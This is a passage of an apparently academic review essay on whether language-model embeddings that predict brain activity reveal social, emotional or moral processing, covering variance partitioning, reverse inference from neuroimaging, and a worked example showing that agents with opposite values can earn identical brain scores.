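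The researchers combined 21 categories with three levels of valence and two of arousal to get 126 features. They added 18 more for inherently emotional content, such as "rotten food". They fitted the encoding models to the responses to 1,440 pictures and tested them on the other 180.

The combined features predicted activity better than valence and arousal alone in all six people, and better than the categories alone in the group and in four of the six individuals. The improvement over categories appeared near regions that respond to faces and bodies, including the posterior STS. Emotion labels also improved predictions more for pictures of people and animals than for objects and places.

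This is fairly good evidence that emotion labels add something to category labels, but 21 categories describe a picture only coarsely. A snarling dog and a sleeping puppy could belong to the same category but differ in posture, teeth and size as well as in how they make people feel. The emotion labels may have improved the predictions by separating pictures that the categories grouped together. Detailed captions would separate them too, but the study didn't include any. It would also help to know whether a person's own ratings predict their brain activity better than someone else's ratings do, since both people saw the same pictures.

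The results also suggest that the effects of category and emotion aren't purely additive. Many voxels remained predictable when the researchers kept only the variance from combinations of category and emotion, and from modifiers such as "rotten". A voxel might respond to threatening animals but not to animals or threats in general, and unique shares of variance for "animal" and "threat" would describe it badly. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its variance partitioning, which assumes that the feature sets contribute independently and assigns any interactions to the shared part.

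Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues argue that the brain combines emotional content with general meaning because this helps people decide what to do. They reduced the voxels' responses to a few main patterns and used these to predict which actions, such as "retreat from", other people would choose for each picture. Twenty patterns explained 40% of the variance in those choices, more than patterns derived directly from the picture labels did.

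### Why social ratings added nothing to film descriptions

The follow-up film study by Huang and colleagues used a much more detailed description of content. Written descriptions of the frames helped to predict brain activity in the 66 participants, but the social features, mainly ratings of valence and mental states, made no significant contribution in any brain region.

The method makes this null result hard to interpret. The researchers used banded ridge regression with 128 visual features, 64 description features and six social features, and used the product measure to divide the explained variance among them. A description of a frame usually mentions who is in it and what they are doing. Two of the social features, the number of people on screen and the presence of a face, were strongly related to both the description and visual features in both films. Huang and colleagues suggest that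 the richer description and visual features may already have explained the variance related to social content.

The sets also differed in quality. The human ratings came from young adults, while the people scanned were between 5 and 22 years old. The researchers averaged the models' ratings over 16 seconds to remove rapid fluctuations, which would also have removed any brief social events. They smoothed the descriptions much less.

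Even the result for the descriptions depended on how many description features the researchers kept. With 128 instead of 64, the descriptions contributed significantly in most cortical regions and did better than the visual features in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes. The social ratings still contributed nothing, and their average share was negative in every cortical region. But we can't tell from the study whether the descriptions contributed because of their social content.

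Samuel Nastase raises similar concerns in *Open reviews* about the *Sherlock* study, in which visual features predicted language regions as well as linguistic features did. Language features are blank whenever nobody speaks, so a regression can score well just by tracking when speech starts and stops. He suggests repeating the comparison using only moments with speech, and measuring how many independent dimensions each feature set has. Both checks would also be useful for social features, since conversations start and stop too.

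### Taking an embedding apart

Another approach replaces the general embedding with named features. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) had four open language models rate every content word of a story on 65 properties, including colour, motion, harm, pleasantness and communication. The models received the ten preceding tokens (words or pieces of words), so "knife" could score higher for harm after "he cut himself with a" than in a sentence about chopping vegetables.

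To check the ratings, the researchers asked 921 people to judge 323 word-property pairs. Each pair appeared without context, in a sentence meant to strengthen the link between the word and the property, and in a sentence meant to weaken it. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average human rating was 3.23 without context, 4.23 in the strengthening sentences and 2.67 in the weakening ones. The models' ratings also rose in the strengthening sentences and fell in the weakening ones. Their correlations with the human averages reached 75% to 81% of the noise ceiling.

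Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, then used the 65 properties to take apart the brain predictions of LLaMA2-7B, a model from 2023. The recordings came from seven people who listened to the podcast stories of LeBel and colleagues. Averaged over the brain, the explained variance was:

| Features | Variance explained |
|---|---|
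| LLaMA2-7B | 3.9% |
| The 65 properties | 2.8% |
| Both together | 3.9% |
| Shared | 2.8% |
| Unique to LLaMA2-7B | 1.1% |
| Unique to the 65 properties | 0.07% |

The properties could therefore account for 71% of what LLaMA2-7B explained. The remaining 29% may partly reflect context, because LLaMA2-7B had access to at least 256 preceding words. LLaMA2-7B also explained almost everything that the properties did, so most of the information behind its predictions can plausibly be interpreted in terms of meaning.

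It is much harder to say how much of that meaning is social or emotional. Kolling and Toneva removed each property in turn and refitted the regressions. Removing "number" had the largest effect, reducing the shared variance by only about 3%. The effects were small because the properties overlap. "Speech" and "human" were correlated at 0.84, and both belonged to a cluster with "social" and "communication". "Unpleasant", "angry", "harm" and "fearful" formed another cluster. The other 64 properties together could account for about 93% of the variance in "human", so removing it takes little information from the regression.

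Removing the 20 properties that had mattered most individually reduced the shared variance by 27% when they were removed together, although their separate effects added up to only 17%. But the researchers chose the groups of properties to remove by rank, not by topic. To estimate the contribution of social content, they could remove the whole social cluster and compare the drop in shared variance with the drop from removing a cluster about motion or time.

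The ten most concrete properties shared more variance with LLaMA2-7B than the ten most abstract ones did, both over the whole brain and in three of four language-related regions. This does not show that the match relies on physical content more than social content, because both sets included social or emotional properties. The concrete set included "human", "face", "body" and "head", while the abstract set included "pleasant", "unpleasant" and "fearful" along with "duration" and "complexity".

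### Emotion after sound and words

*LLM-derived emotion vectors predict MEG responses beyond acoustics and word embeddings* (Ma and Li, 2026) is a conference poster on 32 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and tracks activity far more closely in time than fMRI. Ma and Li used residualisation to remove the brain activity that pitch, loudness and other properties of the sound could predict, and then the activity that word embeddings from Qwen3-8B could predict. The remaining activity was still similar across listeners in parts of the temporal lobes and the left frontal lobe, so it was still a response to the story.

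They also found directions in Qwen3-8B's internal activity for 12 emotions, such as fear and pride, using stories the model had written about each. Every word of the audiobook got 12 scores for how closely its internal state pointed in each direction:

score = (x · e) / (‖x‖ ‖e‖)

Here x is the model's internal state for the word, e is the direction for one emotion, and the double bars denote the length of each list. In a section of the book that the researchers had not used for fitting, the scores predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus on both sides of the brain. The pattern on the right resembled the activity that remained after the researchers removed the effects of sound and words, while the pattern on the left was more like those for sound and words themselves.

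Ma and Li conclude that the brain tracks emotion beyond sound and word meaning, but they don't make clear whether they fitted the emotion scores to the remaining activity or to the original recordings. If they used the original recordings, the scores could have predicted them because of the information that the other analysis removed.

If the study used the remaining activity, the emotion scores' success is puzzling for a different reason. The numerator of the formula is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, so a regression that fully removed x from the recordings would also have removed nearly everything the scores could predict. The scores could still succeed if the removed embeddings came from another layer, especially one that ignores context. But then the remaining activity would reflect everything that context adds to a word's meaning, including who is speaking and what has just happened,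 and the scores might be predicting any of it. A good control would be to test 12 directions from the same layer as the emotion scores, for subjects such as weather, food and travel.

### If social content is part of meaning

The statistical methods subtract general meaning, which Thye, Hoffman and Mirman (2024) object to in *The neural basis of naturalistic semantic and social cognition*. They argue that social knowledge is part of what the word "jealousy" means, because understanding it requires knowing how people feel and behave towards each other. Subtracting the response to non-social communication from the response to social communication also assumes that communication works the same way in both. If it doesn't, the difference is not a pure measure of social thought.

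They cite patients with semantic dementia, which damages the front of both temporal lobes and impairs word knowledge and social understanding. Their own study used brain recordings from 86 people who each watched one of ten films. Part of the right anterior temporal lobe responded to both semantic and social content, whether they measured that content in single words or in whole events.

But there is also good evidence that social understanding doesn't depend on the whole language system, even if the two draw on some of the same knowledge. Thye and colleagues report some of this evidence themselves. Some people with severe language loss after left-hemisphere damage can still work out what others think. In the film recordings, the overlap between semantic and social responses varied greatly from person to person. Paunov and colleagues found that activity in the theory-of-mind network tracked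 silent films closely but hardly tracked an expository text.

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) treats socialness and emotion as two of ten dimensions of meaning, alongside others such as space, time and movement, rather than trying to isolate them by subtracting general meaning. Twenty people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words on these dimensions. The researchers tested how well the ratings explained the similarity between the brain activity of one storyteller and 22 listeners, measured with MEG. Human and model ratings both explained some of this similarity beyond what the sound of the speech explained, and larger models came closer to people. The models differed most from people on emotion, socialness and animacy (how far a word refers to something alive), so a good overall match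 can hide a weaker match on social and emotional content. However, the raters saw each word without its context, which matters a great deal for emotion.

If social content is part of meaning, a full embedding is a poor control for general meaning, because it also contains the social content that researchers want to test. If social ratings add nothing to a regression that already includes the embedding, the brain region may not respond to social content, or the embedding may capture that content better than the ratings do. The second explanation would support the idea that language models carry social information. The film study by Huang and colleagues is consistent with both explanations.

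A positive result is easier to interpret, but what it shows depends on which other features were controlled for. *Early Neural Development of Social Interaction Perception* reports that social interactions in a film predicted STS activity in adults and in children as young as three, even after controlling for visual features and other social features. In *Social-affective features drive human representations of observed actions*, social and emotional features predicted which everyday actions people judged to be similar, independently of visual features and the type of action. These results make it unlikely that social features are predictive only because they correlate with movement or simple visual detail. Neither study controlled for a language model's embedding of a full description. Doing so would have been a stricter test, but it would also have removed much of the social content.

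Changing the stimuli would help more than finding a new way to divide the variance. Researchers could write stories in which the same two people, in the same kitchen, either quarrel or quietly cook separate meals, and others in which they quarrel on a boat or in an office. Social content would then vary independently of topic and setting. Researchers could also control for features that describe the place, the objects and the movements but not the relationship between the people. If an embedding still improved the prediction in the temporoparietal junction, the setting could not explain the improvement.

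## Does activity in a "social" or "emotional" region reveal what is being processed?

If statistics can't separate emotional content from the rest of a story's meaning, researchers can use the brain region to identify it only when activity there is a reliable sign of one mental process. The amygdala, insula and medial prefrontal cortex respond in many kinds of task, so the fact that a feature predicts amygdala activity, for example, is only weak evidence that the feature relates to emotion. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction is a more reliable sign that people are thinking about others' thoughts, although researchers disagree about the region's role in attention.

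### From brain activity back to a mental process

Most brain imaging experiments start with a mental process. Researchers show people frightened faces, for example, and see which regions respond. Reverse inference starts with an active region and concludes that a particular process occurred. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, describes its usual form:

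1. Region Z was active during this task.
2. In earlier studies, region Z was active when people engaged in process X.
3. Therefore, people engaged in process X during this task.

Activity in a brain region proves that a particular mental process is occurring only if no other process ever activates that region. One of Poldrack's examples of the faulty inference is an fMRI study of rats, in which the striatum, a region involved in reward, was more active while the rats suckled pups than after a dose of cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding than cocaine.

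An argument of this kind can still provide evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much:

P(X | active) = P(active | X) P(X) / [P(active | X) P(X) + P(active | not X) P(not X)]

P(X) is the prior, the probability we assign to people having engaged in process X before we look at the scan. P(active | X) is the probability that the region is active if they did, and P(active | not X) is the probability that it is active if they didn't. The left side is the probability of X once we know the region was active.

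Suppose a region is active in 70% of tasks that involve emotion and 30% of those that don't. If the prior probability that a task involves emotion is 50%, activity in the region raises that probability to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15), or 70%. If the prior is only 10%, activity raises it to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%. Emotion is still unlikely, even though the region is more than twice as likely to be active when emotion is involved. Low priors are common because researchers tend to use reverse inference for processes that their task wasn't designed to produce.

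The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two activation rates, here 70/30 or about 2.3. It measures how selective the region is. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong. Raising a prior of 10% to 70% would require a Bayes factor of 21, so a region active in 70% of emotional tasks would have to be active in only about 3% of the others.

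Poldrack estimated a Bayes factor for part of Broca's area, a language region in the left frontal lobe, using BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that concerned language (19%) and in 199 of the other 2,353 (8%). This gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3, so activity there would raise the probability that a comparison concerned language from 50% to 69%. The estimate depends on how the database sorts experiments, and Poldrack considers its categories coarse.

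### Did iPhone users love their phones?

In 2011, the *New York Times* published an opinion piece by Martin Lindstrom called "You Love Your iPhone, Literally". Lindstrom and a neuromarketing company had scanned 16 people while they saw or heard a ringing iPhone. He reported a "flurry of activation" in the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. He associated this region with love and compassion, so he concluded that the participants loved their phones.

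Poldrack (2011) and 44 other neuroscientists replied in *NYT Letter to the Editor* that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies. They added that, in studies of decision making, it is linked more to negative emotions than to positive ones.

That high base rate limits what insula activity could show. Bayes' rule can also be written as

P(love | active) = P(love) × P(active | love) / P(active).

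If P(active) is a third, insula activity can at most triple the probability of love, because P(active | love) can't be more than 1. Even if love activated the insula every time, a prior of 5% would rise only to 15%.

The true limit is probably lower, because the relevant base rate is the one for tasks like Lindstrom's. In *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*, Yarkoni writes that he would be surprised if any picture or sound failed to activate the insula, since the region helps people direct attention to whatever stands out. He suggests the more mundane conclusion that people pay attention to iPhones. He also notes that Lindstrom's study had apparently never been published, so other scientists couldn't check it.

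### How selective are the regions?

Some parts of the insula are more selective than others. Kwon, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent and selective representations of pain, appetitive processes, aversive processes*, combined data from 540 people in 36 comparisons. These covered pain, attraction to pleasant things, unpleasant but painless experiences, and cognitive control (such as holding information in working memory). Average activity across the insula rose in all four.

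The researchers then looked for voxels with good evidence of a response to one kind of task and good evidence against a response to the other three. Of 6,012 voxels, 320 met this standard for pain and 142 for cognitive control, but only 75 did for unpleasant experiences and 14 for pleasant ones. Another 120 voxels, in the upper front part of the insula, responded to all four. *Decoding the Role of the Insula in Human Cognition* (Chang, Yarkoni and colleagues, 2012) describes this part as active in virtually every task in which people pursue a goal.

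The amygdala responds to much more than fear. *Specialization of amygdala subregions in emotion processing* reports that, in 86 people, all four subregions examined responded to happy faces as well as to fearful and angry ones. Balderston, Schultz and Helmstetter (2013), in *The Effect of Threat on Novelty Evoked Amygdala Responses*, found that the amygdala responded more to new pictures than to repeated ones, whether the pictures showed snakes or flowers. According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, the amygdala also responds to extremely positive things and extremely trustworthy faces. The review adds that low-resolution scans may blur together subregions with different roles, so a response to something harmless doesn't rule out a response to threat elsewhere in the amygdala.

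In films, a new scene is often both more novel and more emotional than the one before it. A model whose features track scene changes could therefore predict amygdala activity without carrying information about emotion.

The medial surface of the frontal lobes also responds in many tasks. Yarkoni lists its upper part and the insula among the places where imaging studies most often report activity. In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues found that medial prefrontal cortex and several other regions were more active when people considered "personal" moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others, than "impersonal" ones, such as whether to divert a train with a lever. They took the greater activity as a sign of emotion.

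Poldrack considers Greene's conclusion better supported than most reverse inferences because response times also supported it. People took longer to approve of personal violations than to reject them, as if they had to overcome an emotional reaction. But Quinlan and Cohen (2025) object in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that researchers now discuss the same regions as part of the default-mode network, and that one study linked activity there to how much detail people held in mind, not to the emotional tone of the experience. They also consider this interpretation of the response times discredited.

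The evidence for selectivity is stronger for the right temporoparietal junction. It responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, and the earlier study of story ratings found that its activity tracked thinking about minds but not social interaction. However, activity in or near this region also rises when something unexpected makes people redirect their attention, and researchers disagree about whether the same tissue produces both responses.

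Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, using high-resolution scans of the same people doing both kinds of task. They concluded that the tasks activate two neighbouring regions, which earlier scans had been too coarse to separate. *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes* also reports a clear separation, with theory of mind towards the back. But *Unveiling the Role of Theory of Mind* describes a meta-analysis in which only the back part seemed exclusive to theory of mind, while the front part was involved in both functions. A mask that covers the whole junction may therefore mix the two.

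The two functions may also be related. In *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention*, people read stories in which someone "notices" or "looks for" an object, such as a red tie in a closet. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds of story using activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which suggests that the region represents how other people direct their attention. However, the classifier was only 52.9% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, and the right temporoparietal junction showed no such effect.

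### Which regions respond to moral judgement?

No brain region appears to be used only for moral judgement. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) pooled the locations of brain activity reported in 50 articles. Of these, 22 used dilemmas, in which moral principles conflict, and 28 used cases in which they don't, such as killing someone for money.

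Both kinds of task activated medial prefrontal cortex, both temporoparietal junctions, the precuneus, the orbitofrontal cortex (above the eyes) and the tip of the right temporal lobe. Fu and colleagues compared these shared regions with Neurosynth's maps, and the closely matching terms included "theory mind", "mental states" and "mentalizing" as well as "moral". The regions that respond to moral judgement are therefore largely the same ones that respond when people think about other minds.

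Dilemmas produced more consistent activity than clear cases in the upper medial prefrontal cortex and both temporoparietal junctions. Clear cases produced more consistent activity in the lower medial prefrontal cortex, the orbitofrontal cortex, the right temporal lobe and the precuneus. Fu and colleagues suggest that dilemmas require people to handle conflict and think about mental states, while clear cases rely more on quick emotional evaluation.

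That interpretation depends partly on reverse inference, as the researchers acknowledge for their use of Neurosynth and BrainMap. The two sets of studies also differ in other ways. Of the 30 dilemma comparisons, 28 asked what "you" should do, whereas 24 of the 32 others asked about someone else's conduct. Every dilemma was unpleasant, but many of the other cases were not. When the researchers compared only unpleasant material, no region responded more consistently to dilemmas, although that analysis had far fewer comparisons.

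Fu and colleagues also compared Neurosynth's forward and reverse maps for the word "moral":

| Region | Forward map: consistently active in "moral" studies | Reverse map: activity points to "moral" studies |
|---|---|---|
| Upper medial prefrontal cortex | Yes | Yes |
| Temporoparietal junction | Yes | Yes |
| Precuneus | Yes | Yes |
| Insula | Yes | No |
| Amygdala | Yes | No |
| Lower medial prefrontal cortex | No | Yes |
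| Orbitofrontal cortex | No | Yes |

The insula and amygdala are active in moral studies, but they are active in so many other studies that their activity is weak evidence of moral processing. The last two regions are active in only a minority of moral studies, but their activity is still informative because they are active even less often in other studies.

### Making the same mistake twice

Studies of language models can add a second reverse inference to the first. In its simplest form, the argument is that activity in region R indicates emotion, the model predicts that activity, and so the model has emotion.

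The first step assumes that R's activity reflected emotion in this study. The second assumes that the model predicted R because its features carry information about emotion. Either could be false even if the other is true. Suppose there is a 70% chance that R's activity reflected emotion and, if it did, a 60% chance that the model's success depended on information about emotion. The chance that both assumptions hold is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. If the first figure is 21%, as in the example with the low prior, the chance falls to about 13%.

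The second step can fail because an encoding model usually predicts only a small part of a region's activity. For example, emotion might account for 10% of the variance in a region's activity during a film, attention and novelty for another 20%, and noise for the rest. A model with a brain score of 0.3 explains 9% of the variance. That 9% could come entirely from attention and novelty, even though the region does respond to emotion.

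Researchers call a region "moral" because its average activity is higher during moral tasks than during other tasks. But a brain score is a correlation, so it ignores the average and depends only on how activity varies around it. If every story in an experiment describes a wrong, the data don't include the contrast between moral and other tasks that the label is based on. The model has to predict differences in the region's response from one wrong to another, and those differences may arise because some stories are longer or have more characters.

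Even if both steps succeed, they show only that the model carries information about emotion, not that it has any.

### What a label on a mask leaves out

A mask is a map of the voxels to include in an analysis. When researchers take one from Neurosynth and call it "moral" or "social", they make their first reverse inference before they have any results. A score for the "moral regions" then looks like a measurement of something moral. Karpov and colleagues used masks for "moral" and "theory of mind", and Sourati and colleagues built a social region from six terms, including "face".

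Neurosynth's word counts are an unreliable basis for such labels. *Gene Expression Correlates of the Cortical Network Underlying Sentence Processing* explains that Neurosynth links a term used frequently in a paper to every brain location the paper reports. If a paper about moral judgement also reports where people responded to difficult sentences, those locations count towards "moral" too.

The reverse map excludes regions that are active in almost everything, but the regions that remain may not be very selective. *The "social brain" is highly sensitive* describes the map for "social", which drew on 1,000 studies. The map's values are z-scores, which measure the strength of the evidence for a link, not the strength of the link itself. Suppose a voxel is active in 10% of 1,000 "social" studies and 6% of 10,000 others. The z-score is about 4.9, well past the usual significance threshold, but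 the Bayes factor is only 10/6, or about 1.7. Activity in that voxel would raise the probability that a study is a "social" one from a prior of 10% to about 16%.

Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, has criticised others for reading too much into its maps. Two researchers used the database to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, is "selective for pain". Yarkoni argued in a series of replies, including *Still not selective*, that nothing in Neurosynth supports their main conclusions.

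One remedy is to report results by anatomy, as in "the model predicted activity in the temporoparietal junction, medial prefrontal cortex and precuneus." This wording leaves open whether the reason was morality, other minds or something else. Reporting by anatomy would also show when two masks with different names cover much of the same cortex, as masks for "moral" and "theory of mind" probably do.

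### When a region is good evidence

The value of reverse inference depends on the region, the task and the method. Poldrack regards it as an imperfect but useful tool, although some researchers have taken his criticism to mean that all reverse inference is invalid. *When fixing problems kills personal development* calls that conclusion too pessimistic.

Smaller regions tend to be more selective. When Poldrack repeated his analysis of Broca's area with a cube 4 mm wide, the Bayes factor was 4.5, compared with 1.7 for a cube 40 mm wide. Activity in the small cube would raise a prior probability of 10% to 33%, but activity in the large one would raise it only to 16%. Localizers similarly help because they pick out the relevant voxels in each person and exclude neighbours that do something else. However, a localizer rules out only processes that its control condition also involves. Comparing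 false beliefs with outdated photographs can show that a voxel responds more to beliefs than to photographs, but not that it doesn't respond to sudden noises.

Patterns of activity across many voxels can be more informative than the overall level. Kwon and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish their four kinds of task using patterns in the insula, then tested them on studies held out from training. The classifiers identified pain 75% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. They identified unpleasant experiences without pain only 33% of the time, not significantly better than chance, and often confused them with pleasant ones. Insula patterns are therefore decent evidence of pain but poor evidence of whether someone likes or dislikes what they see.

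Classifiers should be tested across studies because one trained on a single study may only learn to recognise that study's task. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* argues that decoding across many studies gives a sounder basis for inferring mental processes. Large databases also let researchers estimate how often a region is active when a process is absent, which a single experiment can rarely show.

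The task itself can provide the strongest evidence of what people are processing. When people in a scanner rate how wrong an act was, we know before looking at their brain activity that they are making a moral judgement. But they are almost certainly also reading, paying attention and imagining the scene. Researchers have to vary these processes separately to find out which one drove the activity that the model predicted.

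Poldrack (2008) argues that reverse inference is most useful when it leads to further experiments, and it can suggest which properties of the stimuli to vary in them. If a model predicts amygdala activity during a film, for example, researchers could show people new and familiar pictures, some frightening and some not. If the model's features still predicted the amygdala's response among equally novel pictures, emotion would be a more plausible explanation.

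Location is also more convincing when it isn't the only evidence. The "people-centred" voxels that Lepori and colleagues found were mostly around the left temporoparietal junction, but the features were already a reason to think these voxels respond to people, regardless of what the region is known for.

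## Why is representing a value not the same as holding it?

If a study avoids all the problems described so far and a language model's embeddings still predict brain activity during moral judgement, then the model carries information about which acts people condemn. That doesn't mean the model would avoid those acts.

Two agents with opposite values can get exactly the same brain score, so the score can't show which values an agent holds, even with better scanners or larger models. Studies of people suggest that humans can also know what is wrong without being guided by that knowledge, although this evidence is weaker than is often assumed.

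### Information, use and error

A tree's rings carry information about its age because the two vary together. As *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes, this kind of information requires no mind or purpose. A language model may carry information about wrongness in the same sense. Researchers can check this with a probe, but *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses the objection that correlations are easy to find. A probe can succeed even if the model does not specifically represent what the probe detects.

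A representation can be false, unlike information, which is always true (*Is there a future for AI without representation?*, 2025). A rock warms and cools with the air around it, so its temperature carries information about the weather, just as a thermometer's reading does. But only the thermometer has the function of indicating temperature, so only its reading can be wrong.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns these ideas into tests for language models. Harding proposes that a pattern of internal activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

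Take a model whose task is to predict how the neighbours in a story will react to what a man has done. To test for information, researchers train a probe to tell from the model's internal activity whether the act was wrong. The information that the activity h carries about wrongness Z is

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h).

H(Z) is the uncertainty about wrongness before anyone looks at the activity, and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the stories describe a wrong, H(Z) is 1 bit. The probe's average error on new stories, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than H(Z|h). If that error is 0.3 bits, the activity carries at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits of information about wrongness.

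To test whether a model uses information about wrongness, researchers change the model's activity so that plausible probes can recover less of that information, while leaving everything else as it was. If the model then predicts the neighbours' reactions less accurately, it was using the information.

The test for error works in the opposite direction. Suppose the man takes his sister's necklace to have it mended as a surprise, and the model predicts that the neighbours will be outraged. If researchers push the model's internal activity towards "not wrong" and the prediction improves, the original activity had misrepresented the act.

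These tests are hard because wrongness is difficult to separate from harm, anger and sadness. If the change also removes the information that the sister was upset, a worse prediction doesn't show that the model was using wrongness. Harding acknowledges that leaving everything else unchanged is a demanding condition. She also considers it an open problem which probes are good stand-ins for how the rest of the network reads the activity.

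Philosophers disagree about whether the third criterion is needed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that tying representation to one task makes claims about a model less general. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps it and gives an example in which error is explanatory. A small network decides whether two pairs of items are alike in that both pairs match or neither does. One internal state tracks whether the items in the second pair match, for example whether two faces have the same expression. If that state registers "same" for two different expressions, the mistake helps explain why the network's final answer is wrong.

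A brain score doesn't depend on how this dispute turns out. Fitting an encoding model changes nothing inside the network, so a good fit can be evidence that the network's features contain information that predicts brain activity, but not that the network uses that information.

Even a model that met all three criteria might not hold the value. In the example, it uses information about wrongness to predict what the neighbours will say. A con artist has to make the same prediction to know which of his actions would cause an outcry if discovered. Harding's criteria apply to the components of a system, whereas holding a value depends on what the whole system is disposed to choose.

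### The shopper and the detective

Philosophers often describe the difference between tracking something and aiming at it as a difference in "direction of fit". The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If both lists say butter but the man bought margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote.

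A belief is like the detective's list because it is supposed to match the world, while a desire is like the shopper's because the person tries to make the world match it. The two lists can contain the same words, so the difference lies in how the two men use them.

Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a definition in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Roughly, when a person perceives that a shop is closed, their belief that it is open tends to disappear, while a desire for it to be open tends to survive and disposes them to try to get it opened.

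Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that Smith's definition fails on either reading of "perceives". If perceiving that the shop is closed includes believing that it is closed, Smith has used belief to define belief. If it only means that the shop looks closed, the definition misclassifies some beliefs. For example, an experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. Some desires also behave like beliefs. A fair-weather fan wants her team to win, but the desire disappears as soon as the team starts losing.

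Sobel and Copp argue that defining the difference between beliefs and desires by what each ought to do doesn't avoid the problem. To apply the rule that people should give up false beliefs but may keep unsatisfied desires, we must already be able to tell a state that can be true from one that can only be satisfied.

Their objections are good ones, but they count against a definition. They don't show that tracking an outcome and pursuing it are the same. Smith's idea also suggests a rough test for a language model. Suppose researchers tell it that, in a certain town, nobody minds if people take things from their siblings without asking. A record of what the townspeople condemn should now change. A commitment to leaving other people's property alone could survive the news. (The test is only rough because some people's values do depend on what those around them think.)

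Smith also argued that no single state could be both a belief and a desire, since it would need both directions of fit. This argument has a weakness, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Someone who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not for racism to stop being wrong. The belief and the desire concern different things, so one state could perhaps both track the wrongness of racism and motivate her to reduce it. A model's representation of wrongness could likewise guide its choices, but researchers would have to show that it does.

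### Two drivers with the same brain score

Two hypothetical artificial agents decide how to drive a patient to hospital: a careful driver that minimizes harm and a cruel driver that maximizes it. Both encode the harm and speed of each option, but the cruel driver stores harm with the sign reversed.

People in a scanner hear four stories, one about each option. The table uses invented numbers to show each option's harm and speed relative to their averages, the two agents' embeddings, and the response of one voxel.

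| Story | Harm | Speed | Careful driver's embedding | Cruel driver's embedding | Voxel's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an empty bus lane | −3 | 1 | (−3, 1) | (3, 1) | −5 |
| Waits in traffic | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | −5 |
| Takes a rough road that worsens the patient's injury | 1 | −1 | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Drives through a crowd | 3 | 1 | (3, 1) | (−3, 1) | 9 |

Both agents pick the option with the lowest first number, so the careful driver picks the bus lane and the cruel driver picks the crowd.

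Suppose we fit a ridge regression with λ = 4. Harm and speed are uncorrelated across the four stories, so we can compute each weight separately as Σxy / (Σx² + λ). The weight on the first number is 48 / (20 + 4) = 2 for the careful driver and −48 / (20 + 4) = −2 for the cruel driver. The weight on speed is 8 / (4 + 4) = 1 for both.

The predicted responses are −5, −3, 1 and 7 for both agents. The predictions also match for stories outside the regression's training data. For a fifth story with a harm of 2 and average speed, the careful driver's embedding gives 2 × 2 = 4 and the cruel driver's gives (−2) × (−2) = 4.

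The same holds for any number of features and any voxel. Ordinary regression can undo any reversible mixing of a model's features. The penalty in ridge regression can prevent this, but not when the only change is a reversed sign. Let X be the table of the careful driver's features, and let F be the operation that reverses the sign of the harm column, so that the cruel driver's features are XF. For any weights b in the careful driver's regression, try the weights Fb in the cruel driver's. Reversing a sign twice restores the original, and reversing it once doesn't change a square, so

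‖y − XF(Fb)‖² + λ‖Fb‖² = ‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖².

The careful driver's best weights, with the sign of the harm weight reversed, are therefore the cruel driver's best weights.

The two sets of predictions are identical for every λ, so researchers tuning λ on part of the training data would choose the same value for both agents. The predictions and the brain score are also the same on new stories.

RSA gives the same result with two common measures of distance. Euclidean distance depends on squared differences, and

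(−h₁ − (−h₂))² = (h₁ − h₂)².

The bus lane and the crowd, for example, are 6 units apart in both embeddings. Cosine distance depends on the products of corresponding numbers and on the length of each embedding. Since (−h₁)(−h₂) = h₁h₂, neither changes when the signs are flipped.

Reversing the sign of one number in every embedding can change the correlation distance, which many studies use, because this measure first subtracts each embedding's average. The embeddings (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) have a correlation of 0.5, but it rises to 0.79 if the first number in each becomes −2. This still doesn't help to identify the cruel driver, because the careful driver could also store harm with the sign reversed and pick the option with the highest first number instead of the lowest. That would change its correlation distances without changing any of its choices.

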